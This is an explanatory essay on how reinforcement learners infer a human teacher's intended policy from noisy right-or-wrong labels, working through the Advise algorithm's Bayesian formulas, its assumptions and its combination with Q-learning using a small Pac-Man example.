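# Inferring what a human wants from noisy right-or-wrong labels

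## What right-or-wrong feedback is, and what must be inferred from it

In right-or-wrong feedback, a person (the teacher) trains a system (the learner) by watching it act and labelling some of its actions right and others wrong. The method belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies how a system can improve its behaviour by trial and error. It is appealing because people who cannot program, and who may not be able to do the task themselves, can still use it to shape what a machine does. Each label marks only one action as right or wrong, but the teacher usually has a whole way of behaving in mind, which the learner must infer from the labels. How it should do so depends on what the teacher means by a label and how often the teacher gets one wrong.

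### A game with four moves

In *Policy Shaping* (2013), Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues tested their method on a simplified version of the arcade game Pac-Man. The game is played on a five-by-five grid with two food pellets and a moving ghost. Pac-Man can move up, down, left or right. The player gains 10 points for each pellet and another 500 for clearing the board, and loses 500 for being caught by the ghost and 1 for every step.

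A *state* is a full description of the situation at one moment, here Pac-Man's position, the ghost's position and direction, and the remaining pellets. An *action* is one of the four moves. The *reward function* gives a number, here the points, for each action in each state. A *policy* is a rule that gives the action to take in each state, or a probability for each action.

The points from a single step are a poor guide to what to do, because a step towards a distant pellet costs 1 point and so does a step away from it. Reinforcement learning therefore works with a longer view. The *Q-value* of an action in a state, written Q(s, a), is the total reward the learner can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible from then on. Later rewards count for less: a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks them once for every step of delay. If the action earns reward r and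 leads to state s′, then

Q(s, a) = expected value of [ r + γ × (highest Q-value available in s′) ]

Suppose one pellet remains, on the square directly above Pac-Man. The ghost is on the square to the right, and the squares to the left and below are empty. Call this the last-pellet state. To keep the arithmetic short, let the ghost stand still and set γ to 0.9.

| Move | What happens | Q-value |
|---|---|---|
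| Up | Eats the last pellet and wins: −1 + 10 + 500 | 509 |
| Left | Needs two more steps to win: −1 + 0.9 × (−1 + 0.9 × 509) | about 410 |
| Down | Same as left | about 410 |
| Right | Runs into the ghost: −1 − 500 | −501 |

A learner starts without these numbers. *Q-learning*, an algorithm due to Watkins, keeps a table with one estimate for each action in each state and corrects the relevant entry after every move:

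new Q(s, a) = old Q(s, a) + α × [ r + γ × (highest Q in s′) − old Q(s, a) ]

The bracket is the gap between what the move turned out to be worth and what the table predicted, and the learning rate α sets how much of that gap the learner closes with each update. Cederborg, Grover and colleagues set α to 0.05 and γ to 0.9 in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, which used the same moves and points with 26 human teachers. With these settings, if every estimate starts at zero and the learner wins by moving up, the entry for that move rises to about 25. A second such win raises it to about 50, still far below 509.

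A learner that always took the move with the highest estimate might never find out that another was better. One remedy is *Boltzmann action choice*, in which the learner picks at random but favours high estimates:

Pr(a) = e^(Q(s, a)/τ) ÷ (sum of e^(Q(s, a′)/τ) over all available actions a′)

The constant τ is the temperature. When all four estimates are equal, each move has a probability of one quarter. At the temperature of 1.5 that Cederborg and colleagues chose, a move is about 2.7 times as probable as another if its estimate is 1.5 points higher, and about 7.4 times as probable if its estimate is 3 points higher. A higher temperature brings the probabilities closer together.

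All of this assumes that somebody has written down the points. If nobody has, or if learning from points alone takes too long, a teacher can help. The *intended policy* is the one the teacher wants the learner to follow. An *intended reward* is any reward function whose best policy is the intended policy. There are always many of these, because changes such as doubling every score in the game don't affect which moves are best.

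### How a label differs from other guidance

In the last-pellet state, a teacher could give a demonstration by taking the controls and moving up, or a comparison by watching two short clips of play and picking the better one. The teacher could also give a move a numeric score. A right-or-wrong label only marks a single move that the learner has already made as right or wrong.

An error-free demonstration shows which of the four moves the teacher intends. If the learner initially considers all four equally likely, this provides two bits of information, where one bit is the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. An error-free label on a randomly chosen move provides only about 0.8 of a bit on average, because three times in four the label is "wrong", which rules out one move and leaves three possible.

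In exchange, the teacher gets an easier job. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, point out that the teacher has to judge the task accurately but need not be an expert at performing it. Their later survey, *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021), compares the teacher to a sports coach, who usually cannot match the athlete but whose comments still help. A 2018 experiment by Warnell and colleagues, reported in the surveys, gives some support for this. Learners trained on human feedback ended up playing an Atari game better than their teachers did.

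Judging a move right or wrong is also easier than putting a number on its consequences. Cederborg and colleagues observe that a teacher whose numbers stood for future reward would have to estimate everything that follows from an action. If Pac-Man walks into a corner and then escapes cleverly, that teacher has to make the penalty for the blunder outweigh all the praise for the escape. A teacher who labels moves can call the blunder wrong and the later moves right.

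The advantage depends on the task. With a simulated body that has many joints, a person may not be able to tell whether one small movement was good, and Zhang and colleagues think comparing whole stretches of behaviour is more natural in that case. Comparisons can also cover as little as 1% of the learner's actions, although each one may take the teacher longer.

### Weighing a fallible report

Teachers make mistakes, so a learner needs a way to give a label some weight without treating it as certain. Bayes' rule provides a way to do this, as an example from outside machine learning shows.

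A van has scraped a parked car and driven off. A quarter of the vans in town are white and the rest are dark. A witness who gets the colour right 80% of the time, whichever colour it is, reports a white van. The *prior* is the probability of a hypothesis before the evidence comes in: one quarter for white, or odds of 1 to 3. The *likelihood* is the probability of the evidence on the supposition that a given hypothesis is true. Here the report "white" has a likelihood of 0.8 if the van was white and 0.2 if it was dark. The *posterior* is the probability of the hypothesis after the evidence. In odds form, Bayes' rule links the three by one multiplication:

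posterior odds = prior odds × (likelihood if true ÷ likelihood if false)

This gives 1/3 × 0.8/0.2 = 4/3, so the odds are 4 to 3 that the van was white, a probability of about 57%. That is well below the witness's 80% accuracy because white vans were uncommon.

Suppose a second witness of the same accuracy also reports "white". The odds rise by another factor of four, to 16 to 3, or about 84%. Had the second witness said "dark", the factor would have been one quarter, and the two reports would have cancelled. When witnesses are equally reliable, only the difference between the number of "white" and "dark" reports matters. A witness who is right half the time contributes a factor of 1, which leaves the odds unchanged. One who is right only 20% of the time is as useful as one who is right 80% of the time, if the listener knows to reverse the report. Multiplying the factors is valid only if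 the witnesses err independently. If the second witness repeats what the first told her, her report adds no evidence.

The learner's hypothesis might be "up is the intended move in the last-pellet state", and the labels are testimony for or against it. The learner observes the states, its own moves and the labels, and has to infer the intended policy from them. That policy covers up to 10,000 states, because Pac-Man and the ghost can each be on any of 25 squares, the ghost can face four ways, and there are four combinations of remaining pellets. Even ten states with four moves each allow more than a million different policies, and the learner gets labels only for the moves it makes.

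The learner also knows less than the listener in the van story. It isn't told how accurate the teacher is, and it can't be sure which question the teacher is answering, whereas the witness was clearly talking about the van's colour.

### What human teachers did before 2013

Early experiments gave reason for that second worry. In *Cobot*, Isbell, Shelton and colleagues describe a learning program of that name, which they released in 2000 into LambdaMOO, a text-based online community. Every few minutes Cobot chose one of nine actions, such as raising a topic or starting a word game, and users could type commands to reward or punish it. Over five months it took 63,123 actions and received 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 users, about one for every twenty actions. Of those users, 218 gave feedback twenty times or fewer.

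Cobot learned what its most devoted trainers wanted, even though its average reward fell over those months, which would normally mean that learning had failed. One of these trainers liked a word game called a roll call, and Cobot came to choose roll calls for that user 99% of the time. That user and another keen trainer gave less feedback of both kinds as the experiment went on, and Isbell and colleagues concluded that people stop commenting once the program behaves as they wish. They also blamed boredom, since jokes become less funny with repetition, and found that effect hard to quantify. *Cobot in LambdaMOO* (Isbell, Kearns and colleagues, 2006), a longer account, describes another source of noise. Users sometimes rewarded or punished Cobot for replies unrelated to the actions it was learning to choose, and the program credited the feedback to the wrong action.

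In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) asked 18 people to teach a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake. Participants used a slider to send any value from −1 to +1 to a Q-learning algorithm. On average, 69.8% of the rewards were positive. Most participants already leaned towards praise in the first quarter of training, well before the robot was doing the task correctly, so its progress cannot explain the high share of positive rewards. Some participants said they thought it would learn better from positive feedback. Others may have given up on punishment because it had no visible effect.

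Fifteen of the 18 also used the slider to give advice. They rewarded an empty bowl or tray still on the shelf, which makes sense only as a hint about what to pick up next. Thomaz and Breazeal (2006), in a paper also titled *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, changed the learner to accept such hints, and it did better on several measures in a second study.

The tendency for feedback to taper off is less general than later summaries of this work suggest. Those summaries often say that people praise more than they punish and then give less feedback over time. Cederborg and colleagues, for example, credit both findings to the 2006 Cobot paper. In Sophie's kitchen, however, the number of rewards per action rose over the first three quarters of the session, apparently because participants noticed that their feedback was working. They were also paid according to how well Sophie did, in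 a single sitting, whereas Cobot's users were volunteers in a chat room over several months, so it would be surprising if the two groups' feedback had changed in the same way over time.

### Five readings of one label

Whether a learning algorithm converges depends critically on whether the feedback matches the algorithm's assumptions about it. MacGlashan and colleagues found this in 2017 experiments with artificially generated feedback, according to a summary by Zhang and colleagues.

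Suppose the learner moves left in the last-pellet state and the teacher answers "wrong". The simplest reading, used by Griffith and colleagues' Advise algorithm, is that left is not the intended move, with a fixed probability that the label is correct. Reward shaping and the TAMER method instead treat the label as a reward, here a negative number that the learner takes into account when maximising its score. A third reading compares "wrong" with the other things the teacher could have done, including staying silent. The label's weight then depends on the teacher's habits, and silence is evidence too. If teachers grade what they see, "wrong" becomes more probable the further a move falls short of the best one. Moving right into the ghost should then draw a "wrong" more reliably than moving left, which only wastes two steps. Finally, the teacher may be reacting to the learner's present behaviour.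 "Wrong" then means that left is worse than what this learner usually does here, and the same move might earn a "right" for a learner that keeps walking into the ghost.

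## Reading a label as a noisy verdict on the action

Advise, the algorithm of Griffith and colleagues, treats each label as a fallible report on whether the learner has just made the intended move. The teacher's *consistency*, C, is the probability that a label agrees with the intended policy, and the *error rate* is ε = 1 − C. Given C, Bayes' rule converts the labels into the probability that each move is the intended one.

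### From labels to a probability

Suppose the learner has taken one action in one state several times across several games, such as moving up in the last-pellet state. The teacher has answered "right" k times and "wrong" w times. The action is either an intended move in that state or it isn't.

If up is intended, every "right" agrees with the intended policy and has probability C, while every "wrong" is an error and has probability 1 − C. If up isn't intended, the two kinds of label swap roles. Provided the errors are independent, the probabilities of the separate labels multiply:

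probability of the labels if up is intended = C^k × (1 − C)^w

probability of the labels if up is not intended = (1 − C)^k × C^w

Suppose a teacher whose consistency is 0.8 labels the action up "right" twice and "wrong" once. The probability of these labels is 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.128 if up is intended and 0.2² × 0.8 = 0.032 if it is not, a ratio of four to one.

Both expressions give the probability of the labels in one particular order. A learner that kept only the totals would have to multiply each probability by the number of orders in which k "right" and w "wrong" labels could have arrived. That number is the binomial coefficient, (k + w)! ÷ (k! × w!), which is 3 in this example. The probabilities become 0.384 and 0.096, and their ratio is still four. Bayes' rule uses only the ratio, so the coefficient cancels and the order of the labels makes no difference.

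Griffith and colleagues give each hypothesis a prior of one half. The posterior is then

Pr(up is intended) = C^k (1 − C)^w ÷ [ C^k (1 − C)^w + (1 − C)^k C^w ]

Dividing the top and the bottom by C^w (1 − C)^w leaves only the difference k − w in the exponents. This difference is the *label balance*, written Δ:

Pr(up is intended) = C^Δ ÷ [ C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ ]

Two "right" labels and no "wrong" ones therefore give the same answer as twelve "right" and ten "wrong". The extra information in the 22 labels is about the teacher. A teacher who errs one time in five would produce a split as even as twelve to ten in fewer than one in a hundred sets of 22 labels, so such a split is a strong hint that C is lower than 0.8. The formula doesn't account for this because it treats C as known.

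The effect of a single label is easiest to see in the logarithm of the odds, where Bayes' rule turns from multiplication into addition:

log-odds that up is intended = Δ × ln( C ÷ (1 − C) )

Each "right" label adds ln(C/(1 − C)) to the log-odds that the action was right, and each "wrong" label subtracts it, where C is the probability that the teacher's label is correct. This amount is 1.39 when C is 0.8, 0.85 when C is 0.7 and 0.20 when C is 0.55. One label from a teacher who is right 80% of the time therefore counts as much as about seven from a teacher who is right 55% of the time. As with the witnesses to the scraped car, the amount is zero when C is 0.5 and negative when C is lower.

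| Label balance Δ | C = 0.55 | C = 0.7 | C = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| −1 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 0.97 | 0.996 |
| 5 | 0.73 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
| 10 | 0.88 | 0.9998 | above 0.9999 |
| 15 | 0.95 | above 0.9999 | above 0.9999 |

Cederborg and colleagues used this formula with their human teachers and set C to 0.7 for all of them, a value they say describes a teacher who has significant flaws but is still useful. At that setting, one "right" label and no "wrong" labels for a move raised the probability that the move was good from 0.5 to 0.7.

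### How many labels it takes

To be 95% sure that up is or isn't an intended move, the learner needs odds of 19 to 1. That requires a label balance of ±3 if C is 0.8, ±4 if C is 0.7 and ±15 if C is 0.55.

Reaching a balance of 15 takes far more than 15 labels, because errors move the balance back. If up is intended, each label raises the balance by one with probability C and lowers it by one with probability 1 − C. The average change per label is therefore 2C − 1, which is 0.6 for the teacher with C = 0.8 and 0.1 for the one with C = 0.55.

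Statisticians have studied this kind of problem since the 1940s as sequential testing. In a sequential test, the observer collects evidence until it is strong enough in either direction, instead of fixing the number of observations beforehand. The classic source is Wald's *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945). The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Average sample number* works through an example with the same structure as right-or-wrong labels, in which one hypothesis gives an outcome the probability p, the other gives it 1 − p, and the test stops when the net count reaches a fixed bound.

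A result known as Wald's equation gives the average length of such a test. The average balance at the moment of stopping equals the average number of labels multiplied by the average change per label. Let n be the balance at which the learner stops and P the posterior at that balance. If up is intended, the learner stops at +n with probability P and at −n with probability 1 − P, so the average final balance is n × (2P − 1). It follows that

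average number of labels = n × (2P − 1) ÷ (2C − 1)

For C = 0.8, n is 3 and P is 64/65, so the average is 3 × 0.969 ÷ 0.6, or about 4.8 labels. *First Step Analysis* (Ma, 2026) derives an equivalent formula by treating the count as the fortune of a gambler who wins or loses one coin per play.

| Consistency C | Balance needed for 95% | Average number of labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3 | 4.8 |
| 0.7 | 4 | 9.3 |
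| 0.6 | 8 | 37 |
| 0.55 | 15 | 136 |

The number of labels needed climbs steeply as the teacher becomes less consistent, because each label counts for less and the balance also moves more slowly towards the correct answer. When consistency is near one half, halving the teacher's margin over chance roughly quadruples the number of labels needed, as in the step from 0.6 to 0.55.

Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no other test with equally low error rates needs fewer observations on average. A learner that fixed the number of labels in advance and went with the majority would need about 270 labels at C = 0.55, roughly twice as many as with the sequential test. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Sequential analysis* reports a similar saving of nearly half for a related problem.

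These numbers are for one move in one state. Settling every move in all 10,000 states of the small Pac-Man board would take about 190,000 labels from a teacher with C = 0.8 and more than five million from one with C = 0.55. Cobot's users gave about 3,000 in five months. A learner doesn't need to be 95% sure of every move, and many states rarely come up in play. Even so, labels will leave most states undecided, so Advise combines them with what the learner finds out from the points.

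### When only one move can be right

The formula so far treats each move separately, so praise for moving up doesn't change the probability of moving left. This wastes information if the teacher has a single move in mind, because if up is correct, then left, down and right are wrong.

For Advise, Griffith and colleagues make the stronger assumption that the teacher knows one optimal action in each state and intends to communicate it. In the last-pellet state, the learner therefore starts with four hypotheses, one for each move, and gives each a probability of one quarter.

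Suppose the intended move is a. The labels on a then have the likelihood C^k (1 − C)^w, with k and w counted for that move. The labels on each of the other moves have the likelihood of labels on an unintended move, (1 − C)^k C^w, with k and w counted for the move in question. Multiplying all four and cancelling whatever is the same for every candidate leaves

Pr(a is intended) ∝ C^(Δ of a) × (1 − C)^(sum of Δ over the other moves)

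The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The learner computes the right-hand side for each of the four moves and divides each result by their total, so that the four probabilities add up to one. These probabilities are the *feedback policy*, the learner's estimate of the intended policy from labels alone. Griffith and colleagues also have the learner choose its moves with these probabilities, before any adjustment for the points.

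A small rearrangement puts the formula in a more familiar shape. Let T be the sum of the label balances over all four moves. The balances of the other moves then add up to T minus the balance of a, and the right-hand side becomes

(1 − C)^T × ( C ÷ (1 − C) )^(Δ of a)

The first factor is the same for every move, so it disappears in the division. With β standing for ln(C/(1 − C)), what remains is

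Pr(a is intended) = e^(β × Δ of a) ÷ (sum of e^(β × Δ of a′) over all available moves a′)

This is a *softmax*, the standard way of turning a list of scores into probabilities. It is the same formula as Boltzmann action choice, with label balances in place of Q-values and 1/β as the temperature. The teacher's consistency, C, sets the temperature in the feedback policy, which is about 0.72 for C = 0.8 and about 5 for C = 0.55. A designer who uses Boltzmann choice has to find a good temperature by trial.

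In the softmax form, the odds between any two moves depend, for a given C, only on the difference between their balances. As long as C is above one half, the move with the highest balance is the most probable, and the exact value of C affects only how much more probable it is.

Griffith and colleagues claimed in their 2013 NIPS paper that they did not convert feedback into rewards or values, but one reviewer thought the label balance, Δ, looked very much like a value. They replied that they use Δ only to estimate how likely an action is to be the one to take, and never mix it with the utilities inside the reinforcement learning algorithm. In practice, a high label balance in one state has no effect on any other state, whereas a high Q-value raises the Q-values of the moves that lead to that state.

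To see the formula at work, suppose that in the last-pellet state the teacher has answered "right" to up twice and "wrong" to down once, and has never labelled left or right. The balances for up, left, down and right are 2, 0, −1 and 0. With C = 0.8, the right-hand side of the proportionality is

- up: 0.8² × 0.2^(−1) = 3.2
- left: 0.8⁰ × 0.2¹ = 0.2
- down: 0.8^(−1) × 0.2² = 0.05
- right: 0.8⁰ × 0.2¹ = 0.2

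The result for up is greater than one, so these results can't be probabilities yet. Dividing each by their total, 3.65, gives the probabilities in the third column below. (Griffith and colleagues call the undivided expression a probability, but it still needs this division.) The last column has the answers from the formula that treats each move separately.

| Move | Δ | Only one move can be intended | Each move on its own |
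|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 2 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Left | 0 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Down | −1 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| Right | 0 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

Moving right means running into the ghost. If the learner judges each move separately, it still gives moving right a probability of one half of being good, because the teacher hasn't labelled that move. If it chose moves in proportion to these probabilities, it would go up only 44% of the time and run into the ghost 23% of the time. More praise for up would hardly help. An unlabelled move keeps its probability of one half, so a praised move can never become more than twice as likely as an unlabelled one. If the teacher gave only praise, and only for up, a learner that ignored the points would go up at most 40% of the time.

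Assuming a single intended move removes that ceiling but makes the learner more cautious at the start. When its only label is "right" for up, the learner puts the probability of up at 57%, compared with 80% under the other formula. The calculation is the same as in the white van example.

### One right move or several

Two of the NIPS reviewers questioned the assumption. One pointed out that the paper first states that whether an action is optimal does not depend on the labels on other actions in the same state, but then gives a formula that uses those labels. The other thought it was too strong to assume that people know only one optimal action, and asked what would happen if a teacher alternated between two good ones.

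In their reply, Griffith and colleagues said that Advise can work with either assumption. They preferred a single optimal action because approval of one action then also counts against the others, so the learner gets more out of each label. They wrote that if the teacher approves of several actions, these will still become more likely than the bad ones, but more slowly. They also expected a person to choose one action far more often than the rest, even when several are optimal. They did not separately answer the complaint that the two formulas contradict each other. In a shorter account of Advise, Griffith and colleagues give only the formula for a single optimal action, so the contradiction doesn't arise there.

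The two formulas do contradict each other, because they use the same model of how labels come about but different priors over which moves the teacher intends. One gives each of the four moves an independent 50% chance of being intended, so it starts with 16 equally likely patterns, including one in which every move is right and one in which none is. The other is for a single intended move, so it keeps only the four patterns with exactly one right move.

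The worked example confirms that this is the only difference. Under the formula that treats moves separately, the probability that up is right and the other three are wrong is 0.94 × 0.50 × 0.80 × 0.50, or about 0.19. The same calculation gives 0.012 for left alone, 0.003 for down alone and 0.012 for right alone. These four patterns add up to about 0.21, and up alone has 88% of that, as in the table. The algebra is sound in both cases, but a learner that assumes a single intended move rules out patterns with no right move or with several, which together have 79% of the probability under the other assumption. Only knowledge of the task and the teacher can justify ruling them out.

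On a grid, several moves are often equally good. If the last pellet lies diagonally from Pac-Man, going up and then left takes as long as going left and then up. Griffith and colleagues removed such ties from their experiments. A person labelled the optimal actions by hand for the simulated teacher, and where a state had more than one, the learner lost 10 points for taking any of the extra ones, which left a single best action. Their results therefore can't show how well Advise works when several actions are equally good.

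The softmax form partly handles the case of more than one good move. Suppose the teacher approves of both up and left, and each has a balance of 3 at C = 0.8. Each then gets a probability of 49%, and the two bad moves get less than 1% each. Praise for up doesn't change the odds between left and a bad move, so two good moves gain on the bad ones just as fast as one would. Over time, though, the balances of up and left will drift apart by chance. After 20 labels on each, they will typically differ by about five, which the learner takes as odds of 1,024 to 1 that one is the intended move and the other isn't. This unfounded confidence is harmless if either move will do, but if the points later show that the less favoured move is slightly better, the labels may outweigh them.

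A teacher can also make the opposite mistake and reject good moves. Cederborg and colleagues built a simulated teacher from one winning policy for Pac-Man. It labeled every departure from that policy wrong, including moves from other winning policies. The researchers expected it to do better than their human teachers, but it did worse. On one board, learners averaged 462 points over 1,000 games with labels from people, 444 with labels from the simulated teacher, and 426 with no teacher. On a second board, the averages were 413, 372, and 354.

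Cederborg and colleagues suggest that people may approve of several good strategies. If so, the expectation that a person will mostly stick to one action is doubtful, at least for this game. The experiment doesn't show which formula is better, since all the learners used the one that treats each move separately.

### What the model takes for granted

Both formulas rest on assumptions about the teacher, and Griffith and colleagues argue for some of these more fully than for others.

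Griffith and colleagues assume that the teacher knows the right action. Errors come from "noise in the feedback channel", between what the person means to communicate and what the learner receives, as when someone presses the wrong button. They offer no evidence for this assumption. Whether the teacher pressed the wrong button or misjudged the move makes no difference for a single label, but it makes a large difference for repeated labels, because accidental presses occur independently each time while a mistaken belief persists.

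Three "right" labels on the same action from a teacher with C = 0.8 give odds of 64 to 1 if the teacher's errors are independent. If the teacher instead has firm opinions, a fifth of which are wrong, the second and third labels only repeat the first, and the odds stay at 4 to 1. Cederborg and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that independence is an approximation, since a teacher who has misjudged an action once is more likely to misjudge it again.

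Griffith and colleagues argue that, given enough time, labels will lead the learner to the optimal policy with certainty, as long as some labels arrive and C, the probability that a label is correct, isn't exactly one half. If labeling errors are independent, this follows from the law of large numbers, because the number of "right" labels minus "wrong" labels for an intended move changes by 2C − 1 per label on average, so the log-odds that the move is right grow without limit. But if the person has a mistaken belief about which move is right, extra labels only make the learner more confident in the mistake.

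The model also uses one value of C for every state, every action and the whole of training. The argument for this is that it reduces tuning. C depends only on the teacher, whereas the methods that Griffith and colleagues compared with Advise have up to three settings that someone has to retune when the game gets bigger. They concede that a fixed C may not be good enough for real people, and propose estimating it during training as future work.

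Using a single C also assumes that the teacher is equally accurate about good moves and bad ones. The people who taught Sophie to bake were generous with praise. A similarly generous teacher might answer "right" to 95% of intended moves and 40% of unintended ones. A "right" from this teacher multiplies the odds that the move was intended by 0.95 ÷ 0.40, or about 2.4, while a "wrong" divides them by 0.60 ÷ 0.05, or 12. Starting from even odds, one label of each kind leaves the odds at about 5 to 1 against the move, but Advise still gives even odds because the label balance is zero. The learner would need to count this teacher's "right" and "wrong" labels separately.

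The intended policy also has to stay the same throughout training. One of the NIPS reviewers gave the example of how psychologists train a rat to pull a chain. The trainer rewards the rat for going near the chain, then only for touching it, and finally only for pulling it. A teacher who did this with labels would call the same action right at first and wrong later, and the two sets of labels would cancel out. Griffith and colleagues answered that the early labels would still steer the learner towards the useful part of the task, where it could learn the proper behaviour from the reward function. That is plausible for a game with points, but it doesn't help a learner that has only labels.

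Silence carries no information in this model. Because a person won't comment on every action, Griffith and colleagues assume that a label arrives with some fixed probability L. Advise does not require the value of L. If the teacher is equally likely to stay silent after a good action and a bad one, the probability of silence multiplies both likelihoods and cancels, just as the binomial coefficient did. It does not cancel if the teacher tends to comment only on mistakes.

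Finally, each label has to refer to the action the learner has just performed. Griffith and colleagues leave the problem of matching labels to earlier actions for future work. One reviewer was partly right that Advise has an advantage here, because late labels look like inconsistent ones and Advise tolerates inconsistency. But late labels can also make a "right" weaker evidence than a "wrong". Suppose a teacher never errs, but one label in five arrives a move late, and the learner makes the intended move 70% of the time. A late label is then "right" 70% of the time, whichever move it lands on, so 94% of the labels on intended moves are correct, compared with 86% of those on unintended moves. A "right" multiplies the odds that the move was intended by about 7, while a "wrong" divides them by about 14, so late labels have a similar effect to excessive praise. The imbalance also changes as the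 learner improves, because more of the late labels are then "right".

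## Acting on the inferred policy

A learner that plays for points while a teacher labels its moves has two guides to what to do next: the feedback policy, and its own policy learned from the points. Advise multiplies them. It takes the probability of each move under one policy times its probability under the other, then divides by the total so that the results add up to one:

Pr(a) = own(a) × feedback(a) ÷ (sum of own(a′) × feedback(a′) over all available moves a′)

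Suppose that in the last-pellet state the learner has mostly won by going round to the left, and its own policy still favours that move. The labels are again two "right" for up and one "wrong" for down. The table shows what the learner does for teacher consistencies of 0.8 and 0.55.

| Move | Own policy | Feedback policy, C = 0.8 | Combined, C = 0.8 | Feedback policy, C = 0.55 | Combined, C = 0.55 |
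|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0.20 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| Left | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| Down | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Right | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.09 |

The learner's own policy favours left over up by 5 to 2. At C = 0.8 the labels favour up over left by 16 to 1, and multiplying the two gives odds of 6.4 to 1 for up. At C = 0.55 the labels favour up by only 1.5 to 1, so left remains more likely. At C = 0.51 the labels change no move's probability by more than two percentage points, and at C = 0.5 they have no effect because the feedback policy gives every move the same probability.

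### When multiplying is correct

For this step, Griffith and colleagues cite a technical note from astronomy. Bailer-Jones and Smith (2011), in *Combining probabilities*, work out how to merge the verdicts of separate classifiers, such as one that judges from an object's spectrum whether it is a star and another that judges from its brightness. Their rule has one more term than Advise's:

Pr(a is right, given labels and experience) ∝ Pr(a is right, given labels) × Pr(a is right, given experience) ÷ Pr(a is right)

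The last term is the prior. By Bayes' rule, the combined posterior is proportional to the prior times the likelihood of all the evidence. If the labels and the experience are independent given the right move, that likelihood is the product of their separate likelihoods. Each of the two policies is already a posterior that includes the prior, so multiplying them counts the prior twice, and dividing by the prior removes the extra copy.

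With an even prior, the division changes nothing, because it divides every move's probability by the same number. Advise starts from an even prior, so its simpler rule is correct in this respect, but it would not be with an uneven prior. Suppose the learner has good reason to start with 70% on up and 10% on each of the other moves, and has seen no labels and no points. Both policies then equal the prior, and their product puts 94% on up.

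The independence condition is harder to meet. Suppose the ghost happens to turn away just as Pac-Man walks towards it and takes a pellet. The points go up, and a teacher who judges by the score answers "right". The product then counts the same lucky event twice, giving odds of 16 to 1 if the event alone would justify 4 to 1. Labels are also counted twice if the learner has already added them to its rewards, because its own policy then reflects them. Bailer-Jones and Smith point out that combining dependent sources requires their joint distribution, which here would be a model of how the labels and the points vary together.

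However, it does no harm for the labels to influence which moves the learner tries, because the points that follow a move depend on the game, not on why the learner made it.

### How sure the learner is of its own policy

The product rule also needs the learner's own policy to be a set of probabilities that each move is right. Boltzmann action choice doesn't supply these, because it takes no account of how much experience lies behind the estimates. Multiplying it by the softmax form of the feedback policy gives

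Pr(a) ∝ e^(Q(s, a)/τ + β × Δ of a)

so each label counts for as much as β × τ points. With C = 0.8 and a temperature of 1.5, that is about 2 points. A single win by moving up adds about 25 points to the estimate for that move, which is as much as twelve labels.

Griffith and colleagues used a method that does keep track of uncertainty, from *Bayesian Q-learning* (Dearden, Friedman and Russell, 1998). The method replaces each entry in the table of Q-values with a probability distribution over the average total reward after a move and how much that total varies. To choose a move, the learner draws one value at random from each move's distribution and takes the highest. The chance of picking a move therefore equals the learner's probability that the move is best. Griffith and colleagues repeated the draw many times and counted how often each move came out highest, which gave them the policy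 to multiply by the labels.

Updating those beliefs is difficult. After a move, the learner observes one reward and the next state, but it needs the total reward from that move to the end of the game. It has to estimate the rest from its current beliefs about the next state. In the simpler of the two updates that Dearden and colleagues propose, the learner treats the estimated total as though it had observed it. It therefore mistakes its uncertainty about the later rewards for wide variation in the totals, when it should remain uncertain about their average. It becomes sure of the average too soon, stops exploring and may settle on a poor strategy. The second update avoids this but requires numerical integration at every step.

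Griffith and colleagues also found that Bayesian Q-learning converged too quickly. They kept the product rule but added a parameter, θ, that makes the learner explore more. They took it from *Competing with Humans at Fantasy Football* (Matthews, Ramchurn and Chalkiadakis, 2012), which describes a program that picks teams. They tuned θ by hand until Bayesian Q-learning performed close to optimally, settling on 0.5 in Pac-Man and 0.0001 in Frogger, a game about crossing a busy road. The complete learner therefore had a setting that differed 5,000-fold between two small games, even if C depends only on the teacher, as they argue.

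One of the NIPS reviewers objected that multiplication gives both sources equal weight even if one is less reliable, and suggested using C to judge how far to trust the labels. Griffith and colleagues replied that the method already does this. C sets how strongly the feedback policy favours one move over another, and the spread of the Q-value distributions does the same for the learner's own policy. When C is near one half, the combined policy is nearly the same as the learner's own.

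The reply is right about the labels. The reviewer's complaint would apply to averaging, where a useless source still moves the result halfway towards random choice. In the last-pellet state, averaging the learner's own policy with a flat feedback policy would cut the probability of left from 0.50 to 0.375, whereas multiplying them leaves it at 0.50. But multiplication weighs the sources correctly only if each has the right amount of uncertainty, and Bayesian Q-learning was overconfident. Without the correction, the learner's own policy would have had too much weight.

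### When the labels and the points disagree

If labeling errors are independent, a learner that relies only on the labels will, given enough of them, learn the optimal policy in any state it keeps visiting. This is true even if it has settled on the wrong move, because it keeps making that move and collecting "wrong" labels for it, which raises the probability of the other moves.

Multiplying by the learner's own policy can undo this. If a move never has the highest value in, say, 1,000 draws from the Q-value distributions, its estimated probability is zero, and so is the product. The learner then never makes that move, so the teacher can't label it "right", and only a change in the Q-values, not "wrong" labels on the other moves, can raise its probability above zero. A small minimum probability for every move would fix the problem, but without one, an overconfident learner could rule out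 the intended move early on.

So far the teacher's intended move has also been the one that earns the most points. Suppose instead that the teacher wants Pac-Man to go left in the last-pellet state, to keep away from the ghost, although going up is worth about 99 points more. If the learner uses Boltzmann choice at a temperature of 1.5, the points favour up by a fixed amount once the estimates have settled, so the labels will eventually outweigh the points if the teacher keeps giving them. At C = 0.8, this happens when the balance for left is 48 higher than the balance for up.

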